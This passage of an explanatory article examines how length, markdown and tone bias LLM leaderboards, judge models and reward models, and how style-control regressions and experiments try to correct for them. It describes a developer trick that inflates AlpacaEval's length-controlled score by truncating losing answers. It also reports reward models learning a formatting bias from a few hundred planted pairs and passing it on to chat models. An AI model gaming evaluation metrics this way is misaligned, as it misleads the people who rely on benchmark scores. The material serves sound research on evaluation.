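The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer can keep the model's answers that clearly beat the baseline at a similar length and cut all the others to a few characters. The cut answers lose, but the regression attributes those losses to their shortness and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a mild penalty for large values of φ, so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model first and to length second. The penalty lowered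 the manipulated score to 12.2%, which was still more than three times the ordinary win rate.

They compared their method with two simpler ones that others had proposed. One averages the win rates for answers that are longer and shorter than the baseline's. Its correlation with Arena was 0.95, but the same trick raised a score by 41 points. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Its correlation was 0.96, and it was harder to manipulate than the regression, since the trick raised a score by only 3.6 points. However, its result is not a true win rate.

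### How leaderboards use these controls

Arena now publishes its rankings for text, vision, search and documents both with and without style control. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model partly because it is easy to extend with style terms. The company released the code when it was called LMArena, so other researchers can refit the model with different features.

A style coefficient estimated on one kind of task can overcorrect or undercorrect on another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to using the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking by default, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

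In May 2026, Arena added two terms unrelated to style. It had begun turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into votes between two randomly chosen models. In these votes, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Each new term controls for one of these preferences.

SEAL Showdown, a rival leaderboard from the data company Scale AI, also collects votes during ordinary chats. Users occasionally see an answer from their current model beside one from another model, without knowing which is which. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a regression with terms for differences in length, amount of markdown and loading time, and for whether a model was already in use. In the raw votes, answers won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer.

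These are some of the rankings from the launch in September 2025 with each control:

| Model | None | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that the cause could be something the regression doesn't measure. Answer quality is one candidate, because models that reason before they answer are slower, and the reasoning can make their answers better. Controlling for loading time may therefore remove part of the benefit of reasoning. The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh when loading time was the only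 control.

The markdown control had a different justification for o3. Scale AI used o3 through an interface that didn't consistently return formatted text, so the model's answers often looked plain. The control partly corrected for this effect of the test setup, which is arguably fairer than marking the model down for it.

The leaderboards also disagree about what counts as a large difference in length. This table shows the length term for three pairs of answers before any final rescaling, assuming a standard deviation of 500 tokens for AlpacaEval's formula:

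| Lengths | Arena | SEAL Showdown | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0.33 | 20 | 0.04 |
| 520 and 500 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 0.33 | 1,000 | 0.96 |

Arena treats the first and last pairs as equally different, while the other two leaderboards treat the first pair as nearly equal in length. None of these choices is obviously correct. If a leaderboard's formula doesn't match how readers respond to length, some of the length effect will remain in the models' scores.

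### Two features that share one effect

Long answers tend to have more lists, which makes it hard to determine which of the two readers like. Suppose two equally good models receive 200 votes. Model A's answers are sometimes longer than model B's and sometimes have lists, while B's never do:

| Model A's answer | Votes | Wins for A |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, with lists | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Longer, no lists | 20 | 12 (60%) |
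| Same length, with lists | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Same length, no lists | 80 | 40 (50%) |

The full table shows that length adds 10 points to A's win rate and lists add nothing. If we look only at lists, A wins 58% of the votes with them and 52% without, but this 6-point gap exists only because most of the answers with lists were also longer.

Something similar probably happened in LMSYS's results, where the coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression included length. In Chen and colleagues' regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone fell less, from 0.042 to 0.029, once the regression included length and formatting.

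Including both features doesn't always solve the problem. Only the 40 votes in the middle two rows of the table can separate the effect of length from the effect of lists. If two of the 12 wins in the second row had been losses and two of the losses in the third row had been wins, the win rates in those rows would be 50% and 60%, and lists would seem to add 10 points while length added nothing. Changing four of the 200 votes would therefore reverse the conclusion. Without the middle two rows, we couldn't tell whether the 10 points came from length, lists or both.

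Arena has far more votes than this, so chance is less of a problem there. For ranking models, it often doesn't matter how the regression divides the effect between length and lists. If a model's answers are usually both long and full of lists, its score falls by about the same total either way. The exceptions are a model that writes long answers without lists, and a developer who wants to know whether to change length or lists.

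The small coefficient for lists also measures only the effect of lists among answers of equal length. If using a list leads a model to write more, the effect of the extra words is part of the total effect of using a list, but the regression counts it under length.

### What the models' strengths absorb

The βs address much of a common objection to style control, that better models may simply write longer answers. If model A is generally both more accurate and more long-winded than model B, its accuracy raises β_A and doesn't have to inflate the coefficient for length. The regression estimates the effect of length mainly by comparing votes within the same pairing, such as those where A wrote an unusually long answer and those where it did not.

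However, β is a single number for each model, so it can't follow changes in quality from one answer to the next. Suppose A and B answer 100 maths questions. B always gives just the result. A shows its working on half of the questions, which helps it avoid mistakes. Users care only about correctness, and they vote as follows:

| Model A's answer | Votes | Wins for A |
|---|---|---|
| With working | 50 | 35 (70%) |
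| Result only | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 60 (60%) |

The ordinary ranking puts A ahead, with 60% of the votes. A regression that includes length estimates a large length effect from the difference between 70% and 50%. It then predicts that A would win only 50% of the votes at equal length, so A's lead disappears. But A led because it was right more often, and no user cared about length. Style control removed the lead because the regression had no measure of correctness.

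The regression can also underestimate how much readers like length for its own sake. This happens if models ramble on questions they can't answer, because long answers will then be worse than average. Adding expert or automatic ratings of accuracy to the regression would help, as long as style didn't influence the ratings.

Both models answer the same prompt, so its difficulty alone doesn't favour either, but its subject may suit one of them better. If model A is especially good at programming and also writes long answers to programming questions, the regression may attribute some of A's skill to length. AlpacaEval's instruction term reduces this problem, while Arena's basic version has no comparable term.

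The βs also include the effect of any style that the regression doesn't measure. If a model is charming in every answer, its charm raises its score just as accuracy would. In the 2025 extension, for example, Grok-3 fell further when the regression also controlled for tone. A style-controlled score therefore holds only the listed features equal, and researchers choose which features to list. Li and colleagues mention that the list could include words typical of refusals. But a refusal leaves the user without an answer, so controlling for those words would remove a difference in substance as well as style.

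### Randomising the presentation

Li and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis was observational and said they hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown. Chen and colleagues described the 2025 extension as observational too.

The site could fairly easily randomise formatting by tossing a coin for each answer to decide whether to show it with headings and bullets or show the same words as plain text. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the correctness of the answer, any systematic difference in win rates would be due to the formatting.

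Length is harder to isolate. Randomly instructing models to be brief or thorough would measure the total effect of the instruction, including any changes to the facts in the response. Measuring the effect of length with the facts held fixed would require controlled rewrites.

### Using the answers that nobody saw

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose a way to learn from ordinary chatbot use without setting up a trial. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a friendly answer one time and a plain one the next. Athey and colleagues therefore call each conversation a micro experiment on one user. Ordinary records are of limited value because they contain only the answer the user saw, so Athey and colleagues propose also recording the features of at least one other answer the user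 could have seen, and how likely it was compared with the answer shown.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for a bedtime story and 1,000 ask about tax. The chatbot is friendly in 90% of its answers about stories and 10% of its answers about tax. Of the people who want a story, 80% are satisfied whatever the tone, as are 50% of those with a tax question. Simply comparing the two tones gives:

- Friendly: (900 × 80% + 100 × 50%) / 1,000 = 77% satisfied
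- Plain: (100 × 80% + 900 × 50%) / 1,000 = 53% satisfied

Friendliness seems to raise satisfaction by 24 points, even though it has no effect. Suppose the chatbot writes two answers to each prompt and shows one at random. Two answers about a story will differ in tone 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and so will two answers about tax, so 180 people in each group could have seen either tone. On average, 90 people from each group see the friendly answer and 90 see the plain one. Both tones therefore satisfy 65% of the people who see them, and the estimated effect is correctly zero.

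The comparison works even if nobody records what the users asked about, as long as chance decided which of the two answers each person saw. If one answer was more likely to appear than the other, the analysis needs their relative probability to weight the results. Some AI companies provide the probability of each response. For other models, researchers can generate several more answers to the same prompt and count how many are friendly. Either approach adds to the cost, since the model has to write answers that nobody will read.

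Prompts that always produce the same tone contribute nothing to the estimate of tone's effect. If a chatbot is never friendly about tax, we can't learn from its records how people with tax questions would respond to friendliness.

Arena could apply this idea to preference votes by generating a second, hidden answer from each model. It could then compare votes where the visible answer was the longer of a model's two answers with votes where it was the shorter. This would hold the model, the prompt and the user constant. Style control, by contrast, compares a model's long answers to some prompts with its short answers to others.

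Even then, the longer attempt might be better because it includes a step that the shorter one missed. Athey and colleagues say that their estimate includes everything that tends to accompany a feature in the system's output. They argue that a company needs to know this total effect if it wants to make its chatbot friendlier. They are also sceptical of factorial experiments with many features, which need very large samples to estimate all the interactions and may include combinations that make no sense. But their method can't determine whether users liked the friendly tone or the facts that came with it. That still requires an experiment that changes the tone and keeps the facts.

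## Length: padding, cutting and added information

Length is the hardest feature to change on its own, because making an answer longer either adds content or reduces the content per word.

### One answer at several lengths

Suppose someone asks how to boil an egg so the yolk is firm, and a chatbot replies, "Boil it for ten minutes, then put it in cold water." The first three edits below each add 11 words to this 11-word answer, so a regression that measures only word count would treat them as identical.

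| Edit | Text added or removed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Adds "So that's ten minutes of boiling, followed by some cold water." | More words, same content |
| Explanation | Adds "The cold water stops the hot egg from cooking any further." | A reason for advice already given |
| New information | Adds "If you prefer a runny yolk, boil it for six minutes." | A new claim, which could be wrong or unwanted |
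| Trimming | Removes the repetition again | Fewer words, same content |
| Truncation | Removes "then put it in cold water" | A step is missing |

Padding an answer with repetition tests whether an evaluator prefers longer answers even when the extra words add no information. Truncation removes content and tests whether the evaluator detects the loss, so a judge that prefers the full answer may be right. *Judging the Judges* tests the two separately, with some pairs that contain expansions adding no facts and others that contain answers cut to about 40% of their length.

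### Padding the wrong answer or the right one

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether padding could make judge models choose a wrong answer. They used 2,092 questions on medicine, law, science, maths, logic and general knowledge. Each had a correct answer and a flawed one with a single planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing qualification. GPT-4o expanded the flawed answer to about twice its length and left the correct one unchanged. In a separate test, it rewrote both answers in a more formal, authoritative tone, keeping each within 20% of its original length.

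A judge passed a test only if it chose the correct answer in both the plain pair and the altered pair:

| Judge | Right on plain and polished | Right on plain and padded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 92.9% | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 85.5% | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 85.3% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 82.0% | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 62.0% | 28.3 |
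| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 64.0% | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8% | 51.0% | 31.8 |

A judge's accuracy on the plain pairs, minus the share of pairs it gets right in both the plain and padded versions, is the smallest share in which padding can have turned a right verdict into a wrong one. GPT-4o-mini, for example, must have been right on at least 82.8% of the plain pairs, but it was right on both versions of only 51.0%. Padding therefore made its verdict wrong on at least 31.8% of the pairs.

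These figures don't show that judges care more about length than polish, because the padding favoured the wrong answer, while the polish was applied to both answers and favoured neither. The judging prompt also asked which answer was "more accurate, complete, and reliable", so a judge could have mistaken the padding for completeness.

The percentages depend on the source of the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the flawed answers for 200 of the questions, the judges' scores on the plain pairs fell by 18 points on average, although the judges' ranking stayed much the same on most measures. Li and colleagues also padded the rejected answers in JudgeBench, an existing benchmark, to only about 1.5 times their length. They left those scores out of their main results, so the table applies only to answers of roughly double length.

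Padding only the wrong answer can't reveal a bias against long answers, because the padding would help a judge with that bias choose correctly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) lengthened the correct answer instead. They gave five reward models school maths problems with a wrong solution of about 184 words and a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would choose the correct solution equally often at both lengths.

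The oldest of the five, based on the DeBERTa model, did no better than chance when the correct solution was short but usually chose correctly when it was long. Several newer reward models were instead more likely to choose the wrong solution when the correct one was long. Their developers had used training data curated to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. They narrowed the gaps in both directions by finding and removing the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes long solutions from short ones.

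### Length as a sign of information

An earlier account holds that judges prefer long answers mostly because they contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that a judge sees in an answer z to an instruction x into two parts:

Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x).

D is desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness and is meant to be independent of length. H is "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, measured with a form of entropy.

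The test used AlpacaEval's instructions, with GPT-4 as both the writer and the judge. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate against the original was below 50%. Asking for a detailed answer raised both the information measure and the win rate, while asking for a concise one lowered both. The win rate against the usual baseline rose from 21% for answers averaging 146 words to 71% for those averaging 708, then fell to 67% for those averaging 913.

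The pasting result is good evidence that GPT-4 did not simply count words, but Hu and colleagues' account is hard to disprove. They attribute the loss from pasting to lower desirability, even though they define desirability as independent of length. If repetition can lower D and any other addition can raise H, the formula can fit almost any result. Entropy also doesn't distinguish useful facts from invented ones.

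More information doesn't always make an answer better, either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* studied judges that compare answers about images. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was worse in 32% of the pairs, but fell to just above chance when it was worse in 50%.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Researchers can compare answers of similar length instead of padding them. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge then compared each test answer with the reference in the same band. Twenty-five people who work with language models also judged the pairs.

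The table gives win rates for GPT-4's answers under three prompts. The "quality" prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The last column is AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, a regression estimate of what the win rate would be if the answers were equal in length.

| Prompt | Usual reference: people | Usual reference: judge | Matched reference: people | Matched reference: judge | Length-controlled |
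|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% | 54.1% |
| Quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 49.4% |

Matching the lengths cut the judge's gap between detailed and concise answers from 50 points to 27, and human evaluators' gap from 51 to 26.

The length-controlled win rate uses a regression to predict the result at equal length, so it is fairer to compare it with human results that used length-matched references. Hu and colleagues criticise it for being far from the human results with the usual reference, where the answers differed in length. For concise answers, the length-controlled win rate was 35.2% and the human win rate was 10.8%. With matched references the errors are smaller, at 6, 2 and 10 points.

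Matching also has a drawback, because it compares models that write short answers with weaker references. GPT-4's references of up to 200 words won only 21% of the time against the usual baseline. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that changing a reference's length may change its quality. Scores against short references therefore aren't directly comparable with scores against long ones.

They also used the matched references to check whether training on preference data improves a model's answers or only lengthens them. Training the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, an open model, with direct preference optimisation lengthened its answers from 184 words to 267. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the usual references and by 7.0 against matched ones, so most of the gain remained.

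For summaries, a researcher can set the length in advance. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four judge models preferred the longer summary in 74% of the pairs where they picked a winner. The researchers then set every model a target of a tenth of the article's length. A program counted the words and sent each summary back until it was within 10% of the target.

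With the length limit in place, the longer summary won 57% of the time, and the average difference in length between winners and losers fell from about 13 words to 1. The limit made the models choose which facts to keep, a skill that a test of summarising should measure. It would suit open questions less well, because some answers need more words than others. Zarei and colleagues also found that, under the limit, the judges' verdicts often depended on the order of the summaries. In the worst case, a judge chose the same position in 53% of the pairs, regardless of which summary was there.

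### People's choices as a baseline

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared judge models with human annotators on unaltered answers. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judge models did the same, seeing each pair in both orders.

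The judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people chose it in 60.2% of the same comparisons. The human rate serves as an estimate of how often the longer answer deserved to win, so the judges' extra preference for length is 4.7 percentage points.

Without this baseline, the languages would appear in a misleading order:

| Language | People choose longer | Judges choose longer | Difference before rounding |
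|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 77.0% | 74.2% | −2.8 |
| Urdu | 63.9% | 72.1% | +8.1 |
| French | 60.5% | 63.6% | +3.1 |
| Spanish | 53.6% | 62.5% | +8.9 |
| Norwegian | 52.7% | 61.6% | +8.9 |
| English | 53.9% | 61.4% | +7.5 |
| Yoruba | 59.5% | 58.8% | −0.7 |

The judges chose long answers most often in Hindi, but people chose long Hindi answers even more often. The negative differences for Hindi and Yoruba come from three small judges that often failed to give a usable verdict. Without those three, both differences are close to zero and the overall average rises to 6.5 points. The language samples also differ in size and in the models that wrote the answers, so the table can't show that a language itself causes a stronger length bias.

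The difference was largest for naturalness (6.5 points), followed by truthfulness and safety (6.2 each), overall quality (3.2) and relevance (1.4). The safety difference is partly due to the judges calling fewer ties than the annotators. Annotators called a tie in 95% of their safety judgments, which keeps their rate close to 50%. When annotators called a tie on any criterion and a judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 69% of the time.

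For overall quality, the gap between judges and people was −0.2 points when the two answers' lengths were within 25% of each other, but 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that length and content vary together in these pairs, so the pattern doesn't isolate an effect of wordiness.

As with any human baseline, the difference understates the judges' bias if people also like length for its own sake, and overstates it if people miss useful details that a judge notices. Only one person annotated each pair, with a colleague reviewing the work, so the data can't show how much people disagree. Still, the three judges that also appear in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* rank in the same order here. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured length least (2.8 points more than people), followed by Llama-3.3-70B (9.9) and GPT-4o-mini (11.3).

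### Why the estimates differ

One judge can produce several different "length effects". Imagine a judge for which 100 extra words add 0.1 to an answer's strength in the Bradley–Terry model, and each relevant fact adds 0.4. Imagine also that people care only about the facts, which add 0.4 for them too. For two answers that are otherwise equal, the judge's preference for the longer one depends on what the extra 100 words contain:

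| Comparison | Extra facts | Added strength | Judge prefers the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Typical pair of real answers | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Request for more detail | 2 | 0.9 | 71% |

In the typical pairs, people would prefer the longer answer 60% of the time, so a study with a human baseline would report a difference of about 2 points. All of these figures correctly describe the same judge.

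The small length effects that Reber and colleagues found with double rewrites may be closest to the first row. Arena's length coefficient comes from real answers, as in the second row. The roughly 60% preference for verbose versions in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment depends on what their rewriter added.

Padding one answer, like the friendly rewrites, changes more verdicts when the judge sees less difference in quality between the two answers. This could explain part of the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini in Li and colleagues' results, but not why padding had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

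## Headers, lists and bold text

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because deleting markdown symbols leaves every word in place. Researchers can therefore test fairly directly whether markdown itself makes evaluators prefer an answer or only tends to appear in answers they would have preferred anyway.

### Removing the formatting from a fixed answer

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, had seven small open models answer prompts from Chatbot Arena. They picked answers that contained a pattern, such as bold text, and made a second version of each without it. This gave them 200 pairs per pattern, which they showed to seven evaluators. The table gives the share of pairs in which each evaluator preferred the formatted version, counting a tie as half.

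| Evaluator | Type | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Judge model | 99% | 89% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model | 98% | 51% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Pairwise preference model | 97% | 94% |
| FsfairX | Reward model | 96% | 69% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge model | 90% | 76% |
| OffsetBias-RM | Reward model | 78% | 84% |
| Zephyr-Beta | Chat model used as a reward model | 38% | 50% |

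The figures for lists are less certain than those for bold. A separate breakdown into wins, ties and losses implies 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr-Beta.

An evaluator can be free of one style bias and have another. Reber and colleagues found that ArmoRM had little length bias but nearly always scored bold text higher. OffsetBias-RM, NCSOFT's debiased successor to FsfairX, has a weaker bias toward bold text but a stronger one toward lists.

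Because Zhang and colleagues only removed formatting, they estimated its effect on answers that already had it (the ATT). A model had written those answers as lists, probably because the content suited a list. Adding lists to answers written as prose could have a smaller or negative effect.

An evaluator could also produce a 98% win rate for bold while giving it very little weight. The two versions are otherwise identical, so an evaluator that used bold only to break ties would prefer the bold version every time, yet would never let bold make up for a mistake. To measure how much weight bold gets, researchers have to compare the bold answer with one whose content also differs.

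Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which formatting reversed GPT-4's preference between two different answers. In the first, the question is how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers give 148.51 metres. GPT-4 preferred the one with more formal notation, but switched to the other when it was given bold headings and labels. In the second, the question is what the last word uttered at the end of the world will be. GPT-4 preferred an answer that drew on the Bible and Dostoevsky to one with five imagined scenarios, but switched when the scenarios were put in a numbered list with bold titles. It preferred the formatted version even though, as published, that version is missing a sentence from the original.

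These examples show that a reversal can happen, but not how often it does. Both answers to the shadow question are correct, so the bold text may have overturned only a slight preference.

### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested how easily a reward model learns to score formatted answers higher. They started with 71,600 preference pairs and deleted those that contained the formatting pattern. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer was the rejected answer with formatting added, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

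| Added pairs | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, 0.70% is about 500 pairs. The experiment changes only the training data, so it shows that a small bias in the data can cause a strong preference in the reward model. But the added pairs were unusually clean. In ordinary preference data, formatting varies along with everything else, so the same number of pairs would probably teach the model less about formatting.

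The preference then spreads to models trained with the reward model. One chat model used bold in 0.4% of its answers before this training. With a reward model that favoured bold and lists, that share rose to 4% after one round and 27% after three rounds of answering, scoring and retraining. The share of answers with lists rose from 27% to 45% after one round and 56% after three.

Deleting every training pair that contained bold or lists removed 57% of the data and lowered the reward model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 71% to 64%. Training the model to score formatting separately from quality worked better. It reduced the model's preferences for bold and lists to 51% and 53%, respectively, without lowering its accuracy on those comparisons.

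### Switching off markdown inside a reward model

RM-Bench compares right and wrong answers written in different styles, so it gives a better idea of how much style can outweigh correctness. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran it on six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. The models chose the right answer 84% to 92% of the time when it was the more elaborate one, but only 34% to 54% of the time when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Elaborate answers in RM-Bench can be longer as well as better formatted, so this gap combines the effects of length and formatting.

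Sun and colleagues separated out the formatting by intervening inside the reward models. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in markdown and then remove only the markdown symbols. They used a sparse autoencoder to pick the ten features of the reward model's internal activity that responded most strongly and consistently to the markdown versions. One feature they found responds to the asterisks that mark bold text. They set the ten selected features to zero while the reward model scored the RM-Bench answers.

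| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer more elaborate | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Same style | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Wrong answer more elaborate | 46.2% | 53.5% |

Averaged over the six models, the gap between the top and bottom rows shrank from 42 points to 30, while accuracy on answers in the same style hardly changed. So markdown accounts for at least some of the gap. The remaining 30 points could come from length, extra information or formatting signals that the ten features don't cover.

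Removing the features is safer in some models than in others. Sun and colleagues found the features in one reward model and switched them off in another, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 34% to 62%, but its accuracy on the easy ones, where the right answer is more elaborate, fell from 92% to 54%.

### Markdown against prose

*Judging the Judges* compares markdown as a whole with plain prose. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers in both forms, ten each on maths, coding, factual questions, instructions and creative writing. Five judge models compared every pair in both orders and could call a tie. A tie was the expected verdict because the two versions were meant to have the same content. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

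| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Instructions | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Creative writing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.45 |
| All | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

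Each topic score is based on only 20 verdicts, but the low scores for creative writing are consistent across the judges. A judge that rewarded only the markdown symbols would favour them in a poem too. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict lowered the overall score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

These pairs are less tightly controlled than those made by deleting symbols. A model wrote both versions, and turning a list into prose usually means adding connecting words, so some differences in wording may have favoured one side.

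To find out whether people share the preference, two annotators chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time. The judges' results on the same pairs look different depending on how one treats ties:

| Evaluator | Markdown | Prose | Tie | Markdown, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
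| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 23% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% | 57% |
| People | 57% | 43% | 0% | 57% |

Llama chose prose in only one of 30 pairs. When it had a preference, it favoured markdown as consistently as the Gemini models did. *Judging the Judges* puts Llama only 17 points above the human rate because it compares the figures in the first column.

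The human figure is weak evidence about readers in general. One of the two annotators was the study's author, who knew what the pairs were testing. The annotators chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. A third annotator picked the first answer in all 30 pairs, and the study excluded those choices. The reported margin of error of ±13 points covers chance variation in 60 choices, but not the differences between these two annotators and other readers. The annotators also saw formatted headings and bold type, while the judge models read the markdown symbols that produce them.

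The same dataset allows a rough comparison with length. In its 50 padded pairs, Llama (0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24) favoured the longer version, GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12). Markdown had a larger effect than padding on every judge except Llama. All five judges usually chose a full answer over one that cutting had made incomplete (88% to 100% of 25 pairs).

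### Votes on the French arena

Compar:IA is a public arena run by the French government, where users compare two anonymous models, as on Arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,113 of its French-language votes on 116 models, excluding ties. It used a Bradley–Terry model with style terms and measured only the text users could see when they voted.

The table shows how an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All the estimates control for which models wrote the answers.

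| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Every estimate falls when the other formatting features enter the regression, because answers with headers also tend to have bold text and lists. The estimate for lists in the last column is compatible with no association. That column uses only the 127,092 votes with every measurement available, but the smaller sample does not explain the fall in the bold estimate, which was 20.4% on those same votes before Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language.

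An 11% increase in the odds means that the answer with more bold text wins an otherwise even contest 52.6% of the time. Length had a slightly smaller association (8.3%) and variety of vocabulary a larger one (16.8%). Variety is measured within a moving window of 50 words, so it doesn't automatically fall as an answer gets longer. Its association may partly reflect specialised terms, although it stayed positive when capitalised words were excluded.

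Much of the raw association between bold text and people's preferences comes from differences between models. If the regression doesn't control for model strength, the bold estimate rises from 11.0% to 29.1%, because the models people prefer also tend to use more formatting. The 11.0% could still partly reflect quality if a model uses more bold in its better answers.

#### Tasks and subjects

Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts into tasks by keyword and estimated the formatting associations separately for each.

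| Task | Bold | Headers | Lists | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | +38.9% | −0.7% | −1.6% | −1.5% |
| Summarising | +34.7% | +10.2% | +2.0% | −4.5% |
| Code | +28.1% | +6.3% | +2.5% | +13.1% |
| Explanation | +26.7% | +7.3% | +14.4% | −1.0% |
| Ideas | +19.1% | +13.3% | +3.2% | +6.4% |
| Maths | +16.3% | +1.5% | +4.7% | +10.3% |
| Writing | +15.1% | +9.6% | +3.8% | −6.1% |
| Lists and tables | +7.8% | +16.9% | −3.3% | +16.8% |
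| Translation | −11.8% | +3.0% | +12.1% | +23.2% |

The association between bold text and winning is clearly positive in six task categories and compatible with zero in the other three (maths, lists and tables, and translation). The overall estimate for code blocks is close to zero, but this average hides a positive association with winning in coding tasks and a negative one in writing tasks. Lists have a clear association with the outcome only in explanations.

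These results are exploratory, because nobody has checked the keyword method on this dataset and it left about a third of the prompts unclassified. Splitting the votes by subject instead gave a positive estimate for bold text in all 14 subjects, from 15% in education to 64% in politics and government.

#### Longer conversations

About 11% of the votes came after two or more user messages. Formatting had a weaker association with those votes, especially bold:

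| Feature | One message | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +30.1% | +7.4% |
| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% |

When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for length and language, the estimate for bold still fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, while the estimate for vocabulary changed little, from 16.2% to 13.7%. They suggest that bold text and headings act as signposts, which matter most when a reader knows little else about the two models. By the fifth message, the user has also seen how each model handles corrections.

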